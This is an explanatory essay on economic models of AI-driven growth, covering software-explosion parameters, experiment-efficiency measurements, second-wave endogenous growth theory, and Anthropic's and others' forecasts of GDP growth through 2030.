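| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
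| (1 − a) · λ, the gain in speed from more AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The immediate speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6 and equal weights, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total speed-up of 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied speed-ups of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier and weaker AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

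The estimate of how much software could improve is mostly guesswork. They suppose that training the first such AI takes 10^28 operations, while a human brain performs about 10^24 in thirty years of learning, so software could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. They then multiply this by another 10^4 to 10^10 for ways to do better than the brain, such as far more data and better teaching material. No measured gain in training efficiency comes close to these figures, and the largest they cite is a hundredfold gain in three years.

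In 57 percent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happened within one year. In 18 percent, ten years of progress did. Allowing for the time it takes to train each new model changed these figures by no more than two percentage points.

With every input at its median, nearly all of the speed comes from the immediate jump in AI labor, and little comes from the explosion itself. Software at first doubles every 11 days. The doubling time shrinks by 14 percent over about twelve weeks, after which r falls below 1 and progress slows. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 26 times, compared with 32 times if it had kept going at eight times the old pace. In this case, making three years of progress in one does not require growth that feeds on itself.

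The size of the jump therefore also depends on σ. With σ = 1 and equal weights, 900 times as much labor multiplies research input by 30. With σ = 0.71, the manufacturing value, it multiplies research input by only 4.8, and further AI labor could add at most another 20 percent.

### Getting more out of each experiment

AI can also make up for scarce chips by choosing better experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model or person designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for every participant and ran it on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37). In the formula for R, this is equivalent to multiplying E by 2.3 with the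 same number of chips.

This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the models' final results, after all 40 hours, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but their final results haven't improved proportionally. The slower trend may be more relevant, because an explosion requires AI to keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone.

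Two of the experiments directly tested how far thinking can replace computing power. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, though the 95 percent range of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. They also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, since a researcher who knows a result in advance doesn't need to run the experiment. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90 percent of the gap in October 2030.

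The tasks were easier than frontier research in some ways. Each came with a quick and reliable score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, efficiency fell by about half, though four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. None of the 540 AI solutions they classified contained a truly new component, but none of the human solutions did either, so the tasks may not have required one.

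*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. Jaffe and Sherburn added their measured trend to the paper's model. With that addition, if AI did all the research, progress would sustain itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Both results assume that a trend measured on single chips also holds for frontier laboratories, which run large experiments on many chips at once.

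### Algorithms and chips in 2026

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If better models don't need ever larger training runs, frontier-scale experiments don't need ever more computing power either, which weakens the case for Whitfill and Wu's second method.

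Algorithms might have improved more slowly with a fixed number of chips. Training a finished model takes only part of a laboratory's computing power, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, tries to separate the effect of AI assistance from that of added computing power. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 · compute^0.45, so σ is 1. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them proportionally more computing power. METR attributes 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, but part of that would then be due to added chips. Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the speed-up at less than half. With his exponents, it would be 55 percent of 80 percent, or 44 percent. On these assumptions, the AI assistance that made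 Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast would have made it only 1.3 times as fast if the company had not added chips. But Tadepalli infers the increase in computing power from the company's incentives, not from a record of how many chips its researchers used.

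## Do the predictions hold under other theories of growth?

The thresholds for r all depend on Jones's idea production function, in which growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising. A rival explanation for why growth has not sped up comes from second-wave endogenous growth models, in which a larger population develops more products, so each product gets the same amount of research as before.

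The economist Philip Trammell, Korinek's coauthor, summarizes his 2025 paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety* in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, where he calls these the two main approaches in current growth theory. Yet people who forecast the effects of AI have almost always used Jones's approach. Trammell worries that this is partly an accident of Jones's interest in AI. He guesses that the rising difficulty of finding ideas explains most, but not all, of the fall in progress per researcher.

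### More people, more products

Let N be the number of products and Z the efficiency with which firms make each one. In a simple second-wave model,

growth of Z = ν · (R/N)^λ

This is Romer's equation applied to a single product, with β equal to zero. Suppose a million researchers work on 1,000 products and efficiency grows by 2 percent a year. If the population doubles, there are two million researchers and 2,000 products. Each product still has 1,000 researchers, so growth stays at 2 percent.

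Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who noticed in the 1930s that inventors tend to solve the same problem in many ways. Gilfillan found 18 radically different methods of contraception in one book. A larger market supports more such solutions, and each then needs its own researchers.

If the elasticity of substitution between products (σ) is 4, doubling the number of products raises output per person by 26 percent. Population growth of 1 percent a year therefore adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth in output per person.

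Davidson points out that steady growth in this model requires two coincidences: β must be exactly zero, and the number of products must rise exactly in proportion to the number of researchers. A small departure from proportionality would change the growth rate only slowly. If researchers increased by 1 percent a year and products by 0.9 percent, the growth rate would take about 700 years to double. But research has expanded much faster than the population, so if the number of products had only kept pace with population, there would now be far more researchers per product.

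Peretto (2018), in *Robust endogenous growth*, replaces the coincidences with market incentives. When growth starts to speed up, profits rise and attract new firms, which spread research over more products and slow growth again. Growth then settles at a constant rate for a range of parameter values. Davidson suspects that one exact condition remains, because Peretto assumes that the fixed cost of running a firm rises in proportion to its technology. Peretto confirmed to him that growth would not be exponential if the cost were instead proportional to technology to the power 0.9. Davidson says the assumption may be reasonable, since fixed costs might otherwise grow to take up all of a firm's spending or shrink to none of it.

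### Why harder-to-find ideas do not settle the question

Bloom and his coauthors found that it takes more and more researchers to keep improving even individual products, such as chips, at the same rate. This contradicts the assumption that β is zero for each product, but it doesn't refute the wider theory, because firms can abandon a product that has become hard to improve and start on another.

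Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, build a model of this kind. In their example, firms improved film cameras until few improvements were left, and then the digital camera made new ones possible in sensors and software. In the model, firms eventually run out of ideas for each product, but new products keep arriving and overall growth stays constant.

When the model is fitted to American data, with the population growing by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 2 percent a year. If population growth stops, income growth falls only to 1.78 percent. In Jones's model it would eventually fall to zero.

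This optimism depends on the assumption by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues that a new product's initial quality is a fixed fraction of the current average, so it inherits the progress made on older products. If every new product started from the same absolute quality, quality growth would stall and their model would become semi-endogenous. They cite evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than earlier ones did. This supports some inheritance, but it can't show that the fraction will stay constant forever. Assuming that it will is the same kind of assumption as Romer's β of zero.

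Their equations also have an odd implication for AI. The long-run growth rate depends on the cost of improving existing products relative to the cost of inventing new ones:

| What AI does to research costs | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| No change | 2% |
| Halves both costs | 2% |
| Halves only the cost of improving existing products | 6.4% |

The last figure assumes that firms stay below the model's maximum rate of improvement. If AI halves both costs, the number of products doubles and each improves no faster than before. Jones's model has only one kind of research, so growth in it does not depend on which kind AI takes over.

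### The excess-variety problem

Trammell found that almost all second-wave models share an implausible result. If spreading researchers over more products slows progress on each, concentrating them on fewer should speed it up. Suppose the population is constant, λ is 1, σ between products is 4, and efficiency grows by 2 percent a year. If a government repeatedly halves the range of products and moves the researchers to those that remain, each stage lasts half as long as the one before.

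| Years | Products left | Growth of efficiency per year | Output per person at the end | Output per person without cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 50% | 4% | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 10–15 | 25% | 8% | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 15–17.5 | 12.5% | 16% | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| 17.5–18.75 | 6.25% | 32% | 1.97 | 1.45 |
| up to 20 | approaching 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.49 |

At each stage, consumers first lose 21 percent of their output to reduced variety and then gain 49 percent from higher efficiency. Infinitely many stages fit into 20 years. If the government cuts the range to a quarter at each stage, output can become infinite within any period, however short.

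Taken literally, this requires a range that can shrink indefinitely and researchers who can switch products instantly. But an economy with 1,000 products could still halve its range nine times, and the one or two products left would improve at least 500 times as fast as before. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) considers a milder policy, a permanent return to the variety of goods available in early modern times. Under standard assumptions, this would raise welfare as much as a roughly hundredfold increase in the level of consumption.

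Any country, or even a large firm or charity, could have tried to concentrate research in this way. Trammell takes the size of the missed opportunity as a reason to doubt the models. Peretto's approach makes the problem worse, because it lets advances in technology speed up further advances and relies on new products to restrain this process. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, report evidence from a panel of countries that the returns to firms' knowledge are increasing for the economy as a whole. If so, the second-wave account implies that new products are holding back even more growth.

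### How Young's model escapes

Young's model avoids the result because extra researchers soon add almost nothing to a product. The labor that a firm has to invest in a new generation of its product rises exponentially with the improvement in quality. For example, take σ = 4 and a cost parameter at which firms choose to improve quality by half in each generation:

| Improvement per generation | Labor needed, relative to a 1.5-fold improvement |
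|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1 |
| 2-fold | 2.7 |
| 3-fold | 20 |
| 5-fold | 1,100 |
| 10-fold | 24 million |

In the simple model, shrinking the range of products is worthwhile for any exponent λ above zero. Here returns diminish faster than any such exponent implies. A planner would still choose fewer products and faster improvement than the market does, because firms ignore how much their work helps later firms. But the best number of products is well above zero. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues get a similar effect by capping how fast a product can improve.

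Trammell finds some such limit believable, since perhaps no research team could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. But *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* describes such sharply diminishing returns as empirically questionable. They also make the rest of the theory nearly redundant, because if adding researchers barely speeds up progress on a product, there is little need for a growing range of products to explain why growth has not accelerated.

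### What this means for automated research

Trammell concludes that if there is a maximum rate at which production efficiency can improve, however many AI researchers work on it, full automation would give at most double-exponential growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones find this kind of growth in the case where machines do all production and technology improves at a fixed rate.

In the earlier example of that case, technology improved by 2 percent a year. If AI researchers raised that rate to a maximum of 10 percent, growth would start at 20 percent a year instead of 12 and reach about 50 percent after 14 years. The growth rate would keep rising without limit but never become infinite in finite time.

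This calculation leaves out the gain from variety. In Young's equations, products are inputs for other firms, so a wider range makes the whole economy more productive. If the range kept growing with the AI workforce, doubling that workforce would raise output 2.5-fold at σ = 4. The economy would have increasing returns, as in the semi-endogenous model with r at one third, and growth would become infinite at a finite date. The slower path therefore also requires that new products do little to help build more machines.

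The alternative is to accept that concentrating research would work, and that human economies have wasted most of their effort on trivially different products. AI researchers could then produce extremely fast growth by coordinating, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than earlier generations of human researchers and could not copy themselves. Trammell considers this alternative much less plausible. It also has the odd implication that a government could have produced the same growth without AI by subsidizing research on a narrow range of products.

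The two possibilities differ most for the software loop. An AI company that assigns all its automated researchers to its own software is already concentrating on a single product. If β is zero for that product and λ is above zero, the loop explodes, because every gain in software adds researchers and further gains don't get harder. If there is a maximum rate of improvement, software on a fixed number of chips grows exponentially at best. Data on particular programs are some evidence against a β of zero, since the best fit for the chess program Stockfish was 0.48.

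### When AI helps to combine distant ideas

Another group of models looks at which ideas researchers combine, rather than how many products they work on, as in the second-wave models. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat AI as a better way to search through possible combinations, which makes scientists more productive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* adds competition between innovators and finds that more automation can slow growth.

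In this model, a firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. For instance, scientists applied existing image-sharpening algorithms to the blurred first pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope and later to medical screening. Distant combinations fail more often but add more to knowledge when they succeed. A successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovator replaces it.

AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones, so at first firms become more ambitious. But AI also helps their rivals, and a discovery that connects distant fields gives them more to work on, so its inventor loses the monopoly sooner. At high levels of automation, this threat can outweigh AI's help, and firms go back to safer combinations.

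| | Baseline simulation | Alternative simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share at which firms are most ambitious | about 80% | about 25% |
| Automated share at which knowledge grows fastest | growth keeps rising | about 70% |

Less ambitious research does not by itself slow growth, since more frequent discoveries can make up for smaller ones. They do so throughout the baseline simulation, but growth eventually falls in the alternative one.

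The model assumes that more distant discoveries open up more opportunities for rivals. If opportunities did not depend on distance, firms would never become less ambitious as automation increased. The alternative simulation makes this effect of distance very strong. If one unit is the distance at which the success rate without AI drops to 37 percent of its level for neighboring ideas, the model's equations imply that a discovery one unit more distant makes the next innovator arrive 2.7 times as fast in the baseline and 28 times as fast in the alternative. None of the model's evidence supports the larger number.

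*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) finds the opposite order through a different mechanism, in which AI fills the gaps between things people already know. In its model, moderately capable AI can make scientists less ambitious, because they choose questions within the AI's range, and only sufficiently advanced AI leads them to more novel research.

The data are also mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. It also cites Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, shifted basic research toward proteins whose structure had been unknown. Neither study tests whether fear of rivals drives the choice of topic.

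A slowdown in this model is also not evidence against an explosion. The model assumes that AI's price rises in proportion to knowledge, as wages do, so AI never becomes cheaper relative to people. This removes the feedback loop in which better technology makes more AI researchers affordable. The model also has no diminishing returns to ideas, so it can't show whether this feedback would overcome them.

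### Which conclusions depend on the theory

In both the semi-endogenous and second-wave models, growth rises without bound once machines can do all the work of production and research, provided that technology keeps improving. The case for very fast growth after full automation therefore does not depend on Jones's equation. Whether growth becomes infinite at a finite date varies by theory. In the second-wave models, it depends on how quickly returns to research diminish and on whether variety helps production.

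The conclusions about automating research alone are less secure. The thresholds of r > 1 for software and r > labor's share for the spending loop come from the semi-endogenous model. In second-wave models, additional AI researchers may mostly create more products, and growth depends on how they divide their effort. In the recombination models, further automation can slow growth, but in *Bridging Distant Ideas* this happens only when competition severely penalizes ambitious research.

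## Would an explosion in research become an explosion in economic output?

Faster AI research, faster research in general and faster growth in measured economic output are different things, though people often treat them as one. The software loop concerns only the first. An AI company could make its software a thousand times as efficient while drug trials, construction and national income went on much as before. Output could also grow faster without faster research, because AI that prepares tax returns adds to output even if it discovers nothing.

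### From AI research to other research

Most experiments in AI research run on chips, while biologists also have to wait for cells to grow and astronomers need telescopes built. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports on scenarios by the economist Alex Imas and coauthors in which AI takes over the nonphysical part of research. In these scenarios, scientific output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics.

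The weak-link formula shows how such a wide range could arise. At σ = 0.5, unlimited AI labor doubles a field's research input if nonphysical work makes up half of the field's costs, and raises it 15-fold if nonphysical work makes up 93 percent.

Even doubling all research would raise incomes slowly, because most of the eventual 26 percent gain in technology would come after the first decade.

### From discoveries to output

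A better design for a power station generates no electricity until a company finds a site, obtains permits and builds the station. Land, energy and minerals may be scarce no matter how good the design is. Customers also have to change how they work. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920.

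Economic growth also depends on what people buy, because statisticians weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. If software makes up 2 percent of output and its production doubles every year, it adds only about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, and less if falling prices reduce its share. Baumol's cost disease may also shift spending toward services that people want a person to provide, such as nursing or live music.

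Measured output can also miss real gains. If a free AI doctor replaces paid appointments, patients may be better off while spending on medicine falls. New products cause a related problem because they have no earlier price to compare against. An Epoch AI podcast describes real GDP, the usual measure of output after inflation, as "not a quantity."

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy until 2030. Economists from both sides of the debate about bottlenecks wrote it together. Anton Korinek co-wrote, with Davidson, the simulations in which automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough for an explosion. Charles Jones co-wrote, with Tonetti, the simulations in which weak links delay faster growth for decades.

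Both now work for Anthropic, whose research institute published the paper. Korinek heads its research on the economics of transformative AI, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). The podcast Clearer Thinking earlier introduced him as a University of Virginia professor and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Jones has been on leave from Stanford since June 30, 2026, as a paid Anthropic employee, according to a disclosure in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of one of his essays. The other three authors, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, are also on the company's economics team.

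Their model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, employ 62 percent of workers, and AI can take over or assist with their tasks. It does not affect the remaining occupations, because the model leaves out advanced robots. The elasticity σ between tasks is 0.5. The gain in productivity is roughly

labor's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of that work people actually do with AI × gain on that work

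In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. (The gain is in logarithms, so 0.45 means 57 percent.) GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes capital more profitable, so people invest more.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
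| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Growth of the stock of ideas per year | 1.69% | 1.76% | 2.02% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and the stock of ideas by 1.67 percent. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They estimate that people did about 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires that share to increase more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

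The size of the boom also depends on how readily people supply more capital. In the main version of the extreme scenario, the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what capital earns. If it rises by only 1 percent, GDP in 2030 is 21 percent, rather than 32 percent, above the path without AI. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, GDP is 43 percent higher.

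### Where are the AI researchers?

The last row of the table shows that, surprisingly, ideas hardly come any faster in the extreme scenario, even though the economy grows more than seven times as fast as usual. The stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI.

The reason is that the model sets research input, R, to a share of GDP, which is about 3.5 percent in 2024 and 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. The model has no separate stock of AI researchers, so if AI raises GDP by 32 percent, it raises research input by 32 percent as well. The idea production function is Jones's, with λ = 1 and β = 2.86 (Bloom and colleagues' 3.1 converted to this model's units), so r is 0.35. The extra research input would therefore eventually increase the stock of ideas by about 10 percent, but most of that gain comes after 2030.

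This assumption matters far more than the exact value of β. If AI researchers instead multiplied research input by ten for the two years before 2030, with the same λ and β, the stock of ideas would end up about 23 percent above the path without AI. A tenfold increase is the most that the weak-link formula allows at σ = 0.5 if AI takes over work that accounts for 90 percent of research costs and nobody moves to other tasks.

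The model also has no link from new ideas to better AI. Korinek and colleagues choose how capable AI becomes in each scenario, and they describe any gains from AI improving itself as "hard-coded" into that choice. Anthropic's public explanation of the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, acknowledges that the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. Most of the effect of automating AI research is therefore already in the assumptions about AI, so the small effect of research in the table isn't evidence that automating AI research matters little. Korinek and colleagues call their estimates of the effect on innovation a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer thought the paper might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

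The 15 percent growth in the extreme scenario is a large level effect that arrives within a few years, not explosive growth in the mathematical sense. In this scenario, AI can never do more than the 62 percent of work in cognitive occupations. With σ at 0.5, the remaining occupations would eventually limit output, and growth would fall back unless robots took over physical work too.

### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

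In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving rapidly. But they call economic growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

One suggested way to check a growth forecast is to estimate how much richer people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent a year, it would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. This check is useful for forecasts of sustained growth but less useful for a short boom, since growth in the extreme scenario passes 15 percent while GDP is still only a third above its usual path.

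Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model can produce double-digit growth if machines replace workers. But they argue that forecasts of such growth depend on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy economic value.
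- AI automates research, which makes technology grow explosively.

A long list of assumptions like this can make a forecast look less likely than it is. The assumptions are not independent, since AI that could automate research would probably also automate other work quickly. If they were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be 33 percent.

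The assumption about spending fails if people mostly want things that machines cannot fully produce. Examples from Moll and Imas include messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational goods," whose value depends on a relationship with another person. The weak-link argument then applies to what consumers buy, and growth could slow even if AI could do every task in a laboratory.

The need for buyers matters in Anthropic's extreme scenario because workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Nearly all of the additional income goes to owners of capital, who have to spend or invest it for demand to keep up with output. That spending and investment is built into the model, which leaves out shortfalls in demand.

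Cyber incidents would have to destroy about 4 percent of output to reduce growth from 15 to 10 percent in one year, and do further damage each year to keep growth down. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the essay behind his May talk, gives a reason to take the risk seriously. If the economy depends on every link in a chain, breaking one link can do great damage. Weak links might therefore slow the benefits of AI and bring forward its dangers, for instance if someone used AI to hack the financial system.

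### Is automated research necessary?

The assumption about research combines the claim that AI automates research with the claim that technology then grows explosively. The second claim does not follow from the first, because the spending loop does not produce an explosion at the economy-wide r.

A boom might not need explosive growth in technology generally. In Moll and Imas's own textbook example, replacing workers with machines is enough to cause a short-lived explosion. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent while the stock of ideas grows by only 2 percent a year. That scenario does need much better AI by 2030, which automated AI research could provide. Rapid progress in AI alone could let machines take over office work everywhere, even if physics and medicine advanced at their usual pace. Faster research in other fields would matter more later, when growth depended on automating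 or improving physical work.

Moll has also bet on his view, staking $240,000 with Andrew Ho against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. A recovery from a recession does not count, because the comparison is with the earlier peak.

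The extreme scenario would just about decide the bet in MacAskill's favor by 2030. Its 15.4 percent is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6 percent, and adjusting for population growth would lower that only slightly. But the bet does not test everything Moll and Imas predict. If growth rose to 12 percent and stayed there, Moll would win even though the forecast of 4 to 5 percent would have been far too low. The odds of 4 to 1 also imply only that Moll puts the chance of 15 percent growth below 20 percent, a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely."

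### How far can intelligence go without more physical work?

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into intelligence and physical production. Intelligence tasks are those someone could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching require a lot of thought, but they count as physical because someone has to be there.

Both kinds of production contribute to output, and σ between them is below 1 in the baseline version. Better teaching materials help a school only up to a point if its teachers and classrooms stay the same. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. They take their value of σ from Oberfield and Raval's work on American factories, which Epoch AI's researchers also used in their argument about computing power.

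Saturation limits the level of output, but output can grow quickly on the way to that limit. The table applies the weak-link formula, with intelligence tasks making up half of costs and physical production held constant. The last column shows the additional growth if unlimited intelligence brought output to its limit in 15 years.

| σ between intelligence and physical production | Highest possible output, relative to today | Additional growth per year over 15 years |
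|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 11.4% |
| 0.8 | 16 times | 20% |

At σ = 0.7, the value Epoch's researchers used, output could grow at double-digit rates for 15 years even though it eventually saturates. Workers who moved from intelligence tasks to physical ones could raise the ceiling further. If physical output rose in proportion to the number of workers, the ceiling would at most double.

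The evidence for saturation is indirect. Kording and Marinescu point out, for example, that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful and that each additional researcher contributes less to growth. These comparisons cover only the range of human ability, and they don't show how much intelligence could expand physical production, for instance by designing cheaper robots. If σ is above 1, or if technology turns physical tasks into ones AI can do remotely, more AI keeps raising output even after it has taken over all intelligence tasks.

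### Which assumption makes the forecasts differ?

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which researchers at Epoch AI released in 2025, allows much faster growth than Moll and Imas expect. In GATE, investment buys computing power, AI with more computing power takes over more tasks, and the additional output pays for further investment. The pace of automation therefore results from the model, whereas Korinek and colleagues assume it. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, GATE is meant for qualitative insights, not precise forecasts, so its specific growth rates deserve little weight.

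Most of the difference between these forecasts comes from how quickly and how widely AI takes over work across the whole economy. Anthropic's scenarios are the clearest comparison because σ, β and λ are the same in all three. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent above its usual path in the modest scenario and 32 percent above it in the extreme one, a 20-fold difference. The share of work done with AI differs by a factor of 7.5 and the logarithmic gain on that work by a factor of 2.7, which multiply to 20. The scenarios also differ in how much of the work AI does without a person.

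Inputs can matter more than the choice of formula in other forecasts too. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares a forecast by Daron Acemoglu with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. They used the same formula for AI's effect on productivity but got very different results because they assumed different inputs.

The value of σ matters as long as people still do some essential work, which is why it is so important to Kording and Marinescu. It matters much less if machines take over that work too. How quickly that happens depends on research, construction, regulation and how willing firms and customers are to change.

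Jones's essay covers the next 25 to 30 years, about twice the period that Moll and Imas consider. He considers both a dramatic acceleration and "business as usual" possible, but expects something in between. In the published version, growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all weak links. This is compatible with a forecast of slow growth until 2040, because the largest gains come only after most of the weak links have been automated.
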